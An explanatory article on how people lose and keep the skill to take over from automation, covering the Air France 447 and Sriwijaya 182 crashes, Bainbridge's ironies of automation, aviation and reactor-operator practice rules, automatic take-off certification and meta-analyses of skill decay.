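# Keeping people able to take over from automation: manual practice, hand-back periods and adaptive automation

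## Why the ability to take over fades and what is done to keep it

Many automated systems, including airliners, nuclear power stations and chemical plants, depend on a person to take over a task when the automation performing it stops working or a situation arises that its designers did not foresee. Fallback competence is the ability to notice when a takeover is needed and then do the task well enough. People keep that competence largely by doing the task, so they get little practice once the automation does it for them. Psychologists and engineers have worked on this problem for more than forty years, mostly in aviation and process control.

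Air France flight 447 shows what a crew may face when it has to take over from the autopilot. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. It was cruising at about 35,000 feet, with the captain out of the cockpit, when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and the copilot who was flying said "I have the controls". The aeroplane began to roll. The copilot moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by then the aeroplane was climbing and losing speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.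 The captain returned, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall, and the aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA's training records show that the copilot at the controls had practised a similar failure, unreliable airspeed, in a simulator four months earlier. But neither copilot had practised the procedure for it, or flying by hand, at high altitude. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The court found, among other things, that Air France had not given pilots training tailored to iced-up Pitot tubes, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*.

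BEA's list of what went wrong includes failures of both control skills and cognitive skills. The stick movements that upset the flight path were a failure of control skills, which are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. The crew also never connected the lost airspeed with the right procedure and never diagnosed the stall. Those were failures of cognitive skills, which are keeping track of the situation, planning the next step, and recognising and diagnosing faults.

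Vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events, seems to have been the first thing to fail on Sriwijaya Air 182, a Boeing 737-500 that crashed off Indonesia in 2021. This differs from flight 447, where the crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The New Daily's *Faulty throttle, poor pilot monitoring led to Indonesian plane crash* (2022) gives the investigators' account. After take-off, the left throttle lever moved back to as low as 34 per cent while the right one stayed at about 92. The pilots do not appear to have monitored the growing difference, although the engine readings, the levers and the roll angle all showed it. At 10,700 feet the autopilot disengaged and the aeroplane rolled more than 45 degrees to the left. Taking over now required far more skill than it would have if someone had noticed the levers moving apart.

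### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem and is mainly about process plants. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The designer still leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of jobs that nobody could work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automation for faults and, when one appears, either call someone more experienced or take over.

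Taking over requires control skills that decay with disuse, especially the fine judgement of when and how far to move a control. An experienced process operator changes a setting with a few actions and the plant settles smoothly at its new level, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An operator who has spent years watching may have become a novice again, and will then find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

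Cognitive skills fade for different reasons. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

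To take over, an operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can copy down a reading without taking it in.

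Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone already in control of the process could do. The better the automation works, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge based this argument on studies of process operators and early cockpit simulations, but did not test it in an experiment or give figures for how fast skills fade or how often takeovers fail.

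Distinguishing these skills is useful because a remedy for one may not improve the others. A pilot who regularly lands by hand in a simulator may keep excellent control skills and still miss a slowly moving throttle lever on a quiet flight. Better alarms may promptly alert someone to a fault they no longer know how to handle. Training cannot teach operators the plant's current state. Different kinds of diagnosis also need different practice. Bainbridge noted that people can learn to spot some faults from still pictures of a control panel, but not faults that show up only as changes over time, and that learning to recognise familiar faults does not prepare anyone for unknown ones.

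### The routine-failure trade-off

Bainbridge mostly compared having automation with not having it. Later researchers asked whether people take over less well when more of the work is automated. They usually divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one system might flag abnormal symptoms, a second suggest a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and a pump deliver the drug. The degree of automation is higher when the machine covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

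A meta-analysis published in 2013 pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It covered how well person and machine performed together while the automation worked, and how well the person performed alone after it failed completely. Tasks and measures varied. Some experimenters timed how long people took to identify a fault, and others scored the accuracy of decisions or how far a controlled value strayed from its target.

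Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysts worked with rank orders. Within each study they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if performance rose with every step up in automation and −1 if it fell with every step.

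The average tau between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal operation (16 studies) and −0.34 after a breakdown (nine studies). More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. As automation increased, people tended to report less workload (−0.24) and to lose situation awareness (−0.29), meaning their grasp of what the system was doing and would do next. Results for both varied considerably between studies.

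The trade-off looked steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. For that change, the averages were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six studies in the comparison tested people after a breakdown.

Which part of the job the machine takes may also matter. Endsley and Kaber tested thirty people on a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the 18 experiments. Having the machine carry out actions helped most in normal operation but hurt recovery after a failure. Having it choose between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, which does not fit neatly with a rule that the machine should never choose.

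Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Students who have just learned a task have no long-held skill to lose. Their poor performance after a breakdown more likely reflects wandering attention and a weak grasp of the system's current state, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skills that fade over months or years. Rank correlations also give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a tau of −0.34 cannot be used to predict how many takeovers will fail.

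Researchers dispute whether the trade-off holds for experienced operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the effect. Three of the reply's four authors had also worked on the meta-analysis. The laboratory evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well for novices, but applying the same numbers to a working control room would be a mistake.

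### Three countermeasures

Recurrent practice is manual performance repeated at intervals, in a simulator or in normal operations. It helps people remember a skill by refreshing it before they lose too much of it, so the important design choice is the retention interval, the time between the last practice and the moment of use. For pilots, practice often means flying by hand from the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director that displays steering commands (raw-data flying). Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that only a high-fidelity one could teach fast and accurate reactions. Flight 447 suggests that a recent exercise may not be enough if its conditions differ from those of the real failure. There is also no obvious reason why occasional practice would help people stay alert through hours of uneventful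 monitoring.

Hand-back periods, in which an automated task is temporarily returned to the person on a planned basis, address that problem more directly. The person has to read the instruments and act on them, which should restore both attention and knowledge of the system's present state. Bainbridge proposed something similar, a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and added that anyone who found the idea laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead. Operators at one plant apparently did this without being asked, switching the process to manual on night shifts unless management was there.

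A hand-back period also gives some practice, so it overlaps with the first measure. It differs in its intended carry-over effect, which is better monitoring or takeover once the automation is back on. Without this effect, the person is more alert only while already in control.

The remaining measure is adaptive automation, which changes the machine's share of the work during operation in response to a trigger. Under static automation, that share stays fixed. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes static automation as a decision about "who does what" and adaptive automation as a decision about when as well. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a research report for the US nuclear regulator, give poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers. Other designs use a brain signal or a particular event.

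Adaptive automation is meant to keep a person's workload in a middle range. The machine takes on tasks when the person is overloaded and gives some back when there is too little to do, so that the person stays involved. In an early example that Bainbridge describes, a computer took over decisions when tasks began to queue. The threshold was one other task waiting if the operator was steering by hand, and three if the autopilot was on.

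A shift of control during operation is adaptive only if it is triggered by a rule about workload or performance. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have set up an automatic landing when a controller, because of strong winds, sends them to a runway without the equipment for one. They have to fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. This shift is not adaptive, because it was caused by the change of runway.

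In adaptable automation, the person decides when to shift a task. This keeps authority with the human operator, but it relies on people to ask for help, and to give it up, at the right times. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that suggests they may not do this well. People were content to leave most of the work to the computer when loads were light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. An adaptive system tries to do roughly the opposite, but it may hand over a task when the person is not ready for it. With either kind of automation, the person has to know at every moment who is doing what.

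### What a safety claim needs

Whether these measures are good enough depends on the safety claim that a system's designers make. A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a hazard occurs no more often than a stated rate. Where the design relies on a person as the last line of defence, each occasion when the system needs that person to take over is called a demand. A successful takeover prevents the hazard and a failed one may allow it, so the hazard rate depends on how often demands arise and how likely the person is to take over successfully.

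Engineers can often estimate the first quantity from records of equipment failures. The second is a probability about people, and it covers the whole sequence, because an operator with perfect control skills still fails after missing the fault or misdiagnosing it. It also has to describe the operators who will actually be on duty, perhaps after months in which the automation never failed. A claim that leaves this probability out in effect assumes that every takeover succeeds. An experiment in which practice improves average performance is a reason to practise, but it provides this probability only if it also shows how often people succeed in conditions close enough to the real ones.

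## What regulators ask airlines and reactor operators to do

Aviation regulators, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advise airlines to let pilots fly by hand in normal service, but leave the amount to the airline and the captain. The law requires only a few recent take-offs and landings, plus simulator practice of certain manoeuvres. US reactor operators work under stricter rules. Those who work too few shifts in a quarter must return under supervision, and all operators must pass an operating test each year.

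### Advice on flying by hand

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a short safety alert, encouraged airlines to include hand flying in both training and everyday flights. It suggested doing this when workload is low, and outside the cruising levels (roughly 29,000 to 41,000 feet) where aeroplanes may pass only 1,000 feet above one another and normally have to hold their height automatically. Pilots who followed the alert exactly would practise at the height where flight 447 got into trouble only in a simulator. The FAA also noted that long flights carry extra pilots, some of whom may get little time at the controls.

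The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, gave similar advice that April. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to "consider" emphasising hand flying in training and, "when feasible", in service. Each airline was to choose suitable occasions based on altitude, workload, weather, traffic and crew experience, then write the conditions into its manual and agree them with its national authority.

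The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), another safety alert, gives more specific advice. The FAA recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand occasionally, and possibly the entire flight where conditions and rules allow, with captains deciding case by case. It also recommended that pilots practise with different parts of the automation switched off, up to raw-data flying with manual thrust. The FAA advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

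The fullest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that the FAA still lists as active. It has no force of law, but describes one acceptable way for airlines to meet the binding rules on training, and the agency will consider others. The FAA expects pilots to be able to fly by hand at any time, for a whole flight if necessary. It leaves airlines to find opportunities for pilots to practice this, after formally assessing the risks, and asks them to make special provision for the extra pilots on long flights.

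Much of the circular concerns training that resembles a real takeover. The FAA advises airlines to train pilots to take over both when they expect to and when they don't. One suggested exercise is a visual approach that the pilot flies by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. In another, the trim system runs away and the pilots cannot fix it. The FAA wants that exercise to continue to landing. If the instructor stops it once the aeroplane is stable, the pilots don't practise running the checklists, coordinating with controllers or landing a damaged aeroplane.

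Permission to fly by hand may achieve little if pilots think they will get into trouble for it. Airlines routinely analyse flight-recorder data for deviations, and a pilot who is out of practice may produce more of them than the autopilot would. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) asks airlines to dispel the fear of punishment and to accept more variation in the data while pilots rebuild the skill. The advisory contains guidance and recommended practices from RASG-PA, the Pan-American safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. It also asks airlines to encourage crews to fly by hand, particularly on wide-body aeroplanes, and to plan for pilots who return after a long absence. As in the FAA's circular, each airline sets its own conditions after a risk analysis.

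EASA has since become more cautious than the FAA. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) revises the earlier bulletin but keeps most of the original advice. It is still not mandatory, as EASA concluded that the problem did not justify a safety directive, which would have been binding. EASA also no longer asks airlines to agree their conditions with the national authority. But it observed that the FAA's circular allows for extensive hand flying in normal operations, and called for a careful assessment of when to permit it. As in 2013, it wants airlines to monitor how far hand flying increases deviations from their usual precision, and to adjust their policies to match. This is reasonable, though a pilot who knows about the monitoring may leave the autopilot on.

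### What the law requires of airline pilots

Under section 121.439 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aeroplane type, or in an approved simulator, within the previous 90 days. This recent-experience requirement is small, since a pilot can meet it without hand flying any of the cruise or descent.

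A separate rule, 14 CFR 121.423, requires airlines to train pilots in particular manoeuvres. The FAA's circular lists slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from upsets and bounced landings, all flown manually. Related rules cover stalls, a take-off with an engine failure and a hand-flown instrument approach on reduced power. ACT ARC, the FAA's advisory committee on airline training, noted in *Recommendation 16-9* (2016) that the most demanding of these exercises, including full stalls, must take place in a full flight simulator.

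A rule that names a manoeuvre may leave out the conditions that make it difficult. The flight 447 copilot, for example, had practised handling unreliable airspeed at low altitude, but the aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings at cruise altitude.

Airline pilots also take proficiency checks that test their performance on some of these manoeuvres. But the FAA cautioned that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. A pilot who flies only the last part of an approach, with the aeroplane already set up for landing, demonstrates mainly control skills, because planning the descent, managing speed and height, and dealing with a late change from air traffic control all come earlier.

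No advisory text from the FAA, EASA or RASG-PA sets a minimum number of hours, flights or approaches for pilots to fly by hand in service. These regulators also do not specify a level of performance that would show a pilot had practised enough. An airline can therefore follow the advice and still not know whether its pilots could take over from the automation.

### The conditions on a reactor operator's licence

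US reactor operators' licences require a minimum amount of work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the version current in July 2026, requires an operator at a power reactor to work at least seven eight-hour shifts (56 hours) or five twelve-hour shifts (60 hours) in every calendar quarter. Shifts count only if they are in a post that requires a licence.

Operators who fall short of the minimum must spend at least 40 hours doing the job under a licensed colleague's direction before they can resume it. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. At reactors that do not generate power, such as research reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, and operators who miss it must work six hours under supervision before returning.

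Time on shift may give an operator little practice at taking over. If the automatic controls run without trouble for all seven shifts, the operator stays familiar with the plant but does little by hand. Every operator must also complete a requalification programme, which comes closer to recurrent practice. Each programme lasts no more than two years, and the next one follows promptly.

During the programme, operators carry out many control tasks, in the plant or on a simulator. Every year they practise starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling the steam generators or their feedwater by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years they practise other tasks, including responding to a control rod in the wrong position and to the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. The latter is direct practice in taking over from automation.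 However, senior operators may get credit for directing the work of others, which exercises cognitive skills more than control skills.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, may also approve a programme that departs from this list if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job, sets learning objectives and revises the training according to how people perform at work. Every operator must still pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The NRC can require operators who do not pass to complete more training, and prove they have done so, before they return to duty.

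Reactor operators and airline pilots both practise emergencies and take tests, but the requirements for their ordinary work differ. The NRC requires operators to spend a minimum amount of time in the job each quarter. Aviation regulators require a minimum number of landings but have no equivalent minimum for the rest of the flight, even though they advise pilots to practise manual flying then.

### The evidence regulators cite

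The aviation regulators have stronger evidence that there is a problem than that hand flying in service will solve it. Before its 2013 alert, the FAA had seen an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors. In 2022 the FAA added that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of their flying time, usually during take-off and landing. It also reported that accidents and incidents showed a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal events, which it linked to weak cognitive skills. These findings are good reasons for concern, but none comes from comparing pilots whose airlines introduced more hand flying with pilots whose airlines did not.

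In 2013, EASA cited recent studies and its own survey on cockpit automation and concluded that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to handle the aeroplane. This argument too is about the harm from disuse and does not address how much practice would prevent it.

The RASG-PA advisory comes closer to showing that manual practice helps. It cites a simulator test by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. However, the researchers did not assign extra practice to anyone, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

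RASG-PA also quotes a master's thesis by Puentes, according to which pilots regained up to 75 per cent of their proficiency after a break with as little as five minutes' practice. This is encouraging for refresher sessions, but less so for a crew that has to take over without warning. The crew of flight 447 had less than five minutes in total.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. ACT ARC drew on a NASA study by Casner and colleagues, who found that cognitive skills faded more than control skills. Pilots who hand fly by following the flight director's steering commands exercise their control skills much more than their cognitive skills. The FAA's suggestion that pilots sometimes switch the flight director off therefore has better evidence behind it than a general instruction to fly by hand more often.

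### Captain's discretion or a fixed minimum

The FAA's advice against quotas for manual flying came from ACT ARC. Its working group knew of no evidence for any particular quota and recommended revisiting the question if evidence emerged. By 2022 the FAA was asking for "validated scientific evidence" before an airline set a quota. It holds its own advice to a lower standard, as it cites no trial showing that encouraging manual flying at the captain's discretion keeps pilots able to take over.

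There is still a strong practical case for discretion. Hand flying leaves the pilot at the controls with less attention to spare, and the other pilot has to do more of the remaining work while monitoring the flight path. Near a thunderstorm, in heavy traffic or at the end of a tiring night, the extra risk may outweigh the value of the practice. A regulator writing a quota can't judge this for each flight, as the captain can. A pilot who was short of hours at the end of the month might even fly by hand in such conditions to meet the quota. Hours are also a crude measure of practice, since ten hours of steady cruise would probably teach a pilot less than a few difficult approaches.

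A captain can have a good reason to leave the autopilot on during each flight in a month, and so go the whole month without manual practice. Company policy can have the same effect. EASA reported in 2013 that some European airlines required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. In 2025 EASA described the same range in almost the same words. Two pilots with the same licence may therefore have had very different amounts of practice. In 2016 government auditors argued that closer FAA oversight could reduce the hazards of cockpit automation.

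A fixed minimum would also limit the retention interval. Without one, an engineer estimating how reliably pilots take over has to allow for some who have not flown by hand for a very long time, except during take-off and landing.

Most objections to a minimum concern passenger flights. They are much weaker for simulator sessions, where bad weather endangers nobody and the airline can pick a time when the pilot is rested. Requiring a set number of raw-data exercises in the simulator, followed by a test the pilot cannot rehearse, would resemble what reactor operators already do. The right number would be uncertain, but regulators have set minimums before without publishing their reasoning alongside them. The reactor regulation, for example, gives no reason for requiring seven shifts rather than five or ten. On present evidence, the case for a simulator minimum is stronger than that for a monthly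 quota in the air.

### Automatic take-off and AI in the cockpit

Take-off is one of the few parts of a flight that airline pilots still usually fly by hand, and manufacturers have begun to automate it. On 30 November 2026 the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer announced that Brazil's regulator had certified an automatic take-off system for its E195-E2, the first airliner to have one (Charpentreau, *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, 2026). The system engages when the pilots move the thrust levers to the take-off setting. The pilots keep the aeroplane on the runway centreline, with some automatic rudder input. At the right speed the system raises the nose and then controls the initial climb.

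At that moment, the pilots' job changes from flying to monitoring. According to Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, they watch the speed to check that the system raises the nose when it should. If it does not, they have to notice and take over close to the ground, in very little time.

The FAA proposed its own conditions for Embraer's automatic take-off system on 27 October 2026. Ryan explained in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (2026) that the proposed rules allow for sensor errors and the system's tolerances, whereas existing certification rules allow for differences in pilots' technique. With both engines working, the system would be allowed to lengthen the take-off distance by no more than 1 per cent. After an engine failure, the distance would have to stay within the figure in the flight manual. Embraer would also have to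 show that the system did not make the aeroplane unsafe to handle.

Public comment on the proposal closed on 27 November. The conditions alone would not approve the system for use. They are standards for the aeroplane, so they do not cover how pilots would stay in practice at manual take-offs. If airlines adopt the system widely, regulators will have to decide whether an automatic take-off counts towards the three that a pilot must make every 90 days. If it does, a pilot could meet the recent-experience rule without having raised the nose by hand in months.

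EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a first proposal, published in November 2025, that covers assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. One system shown at its conference that September helps crews organise information and compare options, but the pilot still decides. Such an aid could improve decisions in normal service but give pilots less practice at making them alone.

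In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper on AI to what it calls advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. If nobody is on board an aircraft, hand-flying practice cannot provide a fallback. The designers of such an operation would have to rely on a remote operator, whose skills would also need to be maintained through practice, or on a machine that can handle its own failures.

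## Experiments on disuse and refresher practice

Anyone who wants to set a minimum amount of manual practice needs to know how fast people lose a skill they don't use. Psychologists measure this with retention experiments. They train people on a task, ideally until everyone reaches a fixed standard (the criterion), and record each person's final score. Participants then stop doing the task for a retention interval, which may be a day or several years, and try it again afterwards. The loss is the difference between their last score in training and their first score on return. Many experimenters then have participants continue the task to see how long they take to regain their old level.

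To find out how skill loss grows with time, experimenters usually retest different groups after different intervals. Retesting the same people several times requires fewer participants, but each test also gives them some practice. Trials of refresher training use this effect deliberately by having some groups practise during the interval, then comparing all the groups at the end.

### Control skills and remembered procedures

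Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer ran the classic experiment on flying, which they first reported in 1960 and published in 1971. Their trainees had either five or ten practice trials of instrument flying and came back after four months without flying. They had largely kept their control skills. A later report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described such skills as "surprisingly resistant to forgetting" if people had learned them well.

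According to *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, the trainees' memory for procedures declined more than their skill at tracking, the continuous job of keeping the aeroplane where it should be. They forgot static and emergency procedures more than dynamic ones. The trainees who had ten practice trials did better on their return than those who had five.

Spaceflight research produced similar results. In 1972, Sitterley and Berge tested how well people could fly a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit and carry out its emergency procedures. Participants' control of the craft declined only moderately until three months had passed without practice, while their performance of the procedures was much worse after one month. But people do not always forget procedures quickly. Gawron also describes a 1978 experiment in which Johnson taught people to run a conveyor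 painting process with 83 steps in sequence and 24 numerical settings. Seventy days later they showed no significant loss, even though some had practised only with pencil and paper.

These results complicate the advice to fly by hand more often, because a pilot who can still fly a smooth manual approach after a long break may have forgotten what to do when the airspeed reading disappears.

### How much people lose in a month

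Arthur and colleagues made the first widely cited attempt to pool retention experiments in 1998. They combined 178 results, expressing each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing, and those tested after more than a year had lost well over one standard deviation. But half the results came from intervals of a week or less, and only 2 per cent came from intervals of more than a year. The tasks also varied widely, from typing to memorising nonsense syllables.

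In *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each effect size is the change in average performance between the end of training and the later test, divided by the standard deviation. They fitted a straight line relating the size of the loss to the number of months without regular practice. They kept accuracy, speed and mixed measures separate because people can often gain speed by giving up some accuracy, or the reverse.

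Mengelkoch and colleagues used "procedural" to mean remembering which step comes next, but the meta-analysis uses it for skills that people show by doing something physical, such as tracking a target, inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. The dissertation behind the paper, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), excluded tests in which people only recited the steps or answered multiple-choice questions. Many of the remaining tasks require people to remember a sequence, but the results provide little evidence about diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

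| Performance measure | Loss per month, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | Predicted loss at 6 months | Predicted loss at 12 months | Half the training gain lost after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.72 | 1.18 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | 0.52 | 0.90 | 13 months |
| Mixed | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) | 0.96 | 1.33 | 11 months |

Tatel's predicted losses are larger than the monthly rates alone would give. For accuracy, six months at 0.08 standard deviations a month comes to 0.48, but the predicted loss is 0.72 because the fitted line starts at a loss of 0.25 rather than zero. Taken literally, this means people lose a quarter of a standard deviation as soon as they stop practising. More likely, they need to warm up after any break, or the loss is steep at first and then slows, which a straight line cannot show. Tatel also tried curves,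 which fitted the accuracy data better but implied that people at some point improve by not practising, so Tatel kept the line.

Results also varied widely between studies. The length of the interval accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5 per cent in speed. After allowing for time, the underlying results for accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of 0.65. For a task with a predicted loss of 0.72 standard deviations at six months, either no loss or a loss of two standard deviations would therefore be unsurprising. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 29 were longer than six months. The estimates for a year or more rest on few studies, although a year is a realistic gap for someone who supervises reliable automation.

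### What slows the loss

Accuracy fell 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks. People also tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Tatel could not separate these two effects, because the real-world tasks were also more complex. Medical, military, transport and sporting tasks did not differ reliably, so there is no separate figure for pilots or plant operators.

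The effect of initial mastery is harder to judge. Tatel tested whether the number of training trials or the size of the training gain changed the rate of loss, but the results were inconclusive. That may be because the same number of trials produces different amounts of learning on different tasks. Experiments that vary the training on a single task give better evidence. In a 1968 study of simulated space missions that Gawron describes, people who had 60 training trials lost twice as much as people who had 120. Fleishman and Parker found in 1962 that people kept a complex tracking skill very well for up to 14 months, and that their performance depended mainly on how good they had been at the end of training. The advantage of more training may not last. In a 1958 tracking experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people with eight hours of practice were no better after two years than people with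 one hour.

Occasional practice appeared to help accuracy. In studies where participants had some chance to use the skill during the interval, the loss was smaller by 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is most of the average monthly loss. Tatel found no reliable benefit for speed. The comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between different studies, not between people randomly assigned to practise or not. A "chance to practise" could also mean an earlier test, a hospital placement or optional access to a simulator. The comparison supports recurrent practice in general but can't show how much is enough.

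### The first attempt is the one that counts

People relearn an old skill much faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest retention studies, published in 1906, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained in 11 days. Commercial pilots in a 1971 study cited by Gawron needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency.

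Fast relearning helps training departments, but it distorts the measurement of skill loss. If a golfer returns after a year and takes ten putts, missing the first by two feet and leaving the other nine close to the hole, the average hides most of what the golfer had forgotten. Tatel used only the first trial or block wherever possible, but many researchers had published just one score for the whole test. On a continuous task like tracking, people can relearn even within a single trial.

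Tatel concluded that published studies may well understate how much skill people lose during a break from practice. In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation, people performed better after the break than before it. Most of those breaks lasted a week or less, but 122 were longer, and few skills should improve after weeks without practice. Some people may have worked more carefully after the break, gaining accuracy but losing speed. Others may have practised without telling the researchers.

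Only the first attempt matters in a takeover. A test that records operators' best score from three attempts measures how well they can retrain, which is useful to know but doesn't show how well they would take over.

### From an average loss to a pass rate

A loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month sounds small. The calculation below is an illustration of what it could mean for a group of operators, and does not describe any real workforce. Suppose that 95 per cent of operators pass a test at the end of training, that their scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), and that the spread of scores stays constant while the average falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month. The pass mark then starts 1.645 standard deviations below the average, and the share of operators who would pass after *t* months without practice is

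Φ(1.645 − 0.08*t*),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. After six months the average has dropped by 0.48, and about 88 per cent would pass. After twelve months it has dropped by 0.96, and about 75 per cent would pass. An employer who wanted at least 90 per cent of operators to be able to pass at any time would have to retrain them after about four and a half months.

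The failure rate in this example rises fivefold in a year, from 5 to 25 per cent, while the average operator remains comfortably above the pass mark. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Assumed loss of accuracy | Pass at 6 months | Pass at 12 months | Falls below 90% after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 a month (low end of the confidence interval) | 90% | 82% | 6 months |
| 0.08 a month | 88% | 75% | 4.5 months |
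| 0.10 a month (high end) | 85% | 67% | 3.5 months |
| Tatel's full line, including the initial drop of 0.25 | 82% | 68% | 1.5 months |

Assuming that the spread of operators' scores stays constant probably overestimates the pass rate. In a 1970 balancing experiment that Gawron cites, people with good balance improved over a 14-day break while those with poor balance got worse. If the spread widened by a quarter over six months, about 82 per cent of operators would pass instead of 88.

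A higher initial pass rate means fewer failures, but the proportional increase in failures is then larger. If 99.9 per cent passed at first, the same monthly loss would raise failures from one in a thousand to about 17 in a thousand after a year. This result assumes that real operators' scores follow the bell curve even in its far tail, which nobody has checked. This method gives a reasonable first guess at the practice interval, which an employer should then correct using unannounced tests of its own staff.

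### Why experts may differ

Most people in retention experiments learned the task over hours or days and then stopped practising, whereas an airline captain may have flown by hand for thousands of hours before automation took over most of the work. With enough repetition, people learn to perform a skill quickly and with little conscious effort, though few reach this stage in ordinary training. Skills practised to that point ought to fade more slowly.

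In 1973, Wilson compared simulated carrier landings by 15 naval aviators, some of whom were flying regularly while others had not flown for one or two years. Gawron reports that those who had stopped for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, and that a second year without flying made no further difference. With only 15 aviators in three groups, though, the study could easily have missed an important loss of skill.

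Experience protects less against skill loss in tasks that even experts have rarely done. In 1967 Cotterman and Wood had twelve test pilots practise a simulated lunar landing and retested them after 4 to 13 weeks. The longer the gap, the less likely they were to land successfully. The pilots were highly skilled, but landing on the Moon was new to them. An airline pilot may be in a similar position with a stall at high altitude, which most pilots meet only in a few training sessions. The novices' rate of loss probably overstates how quickly experienced pilots lose skill at routine landings, but it may be about right for rare emergencies.

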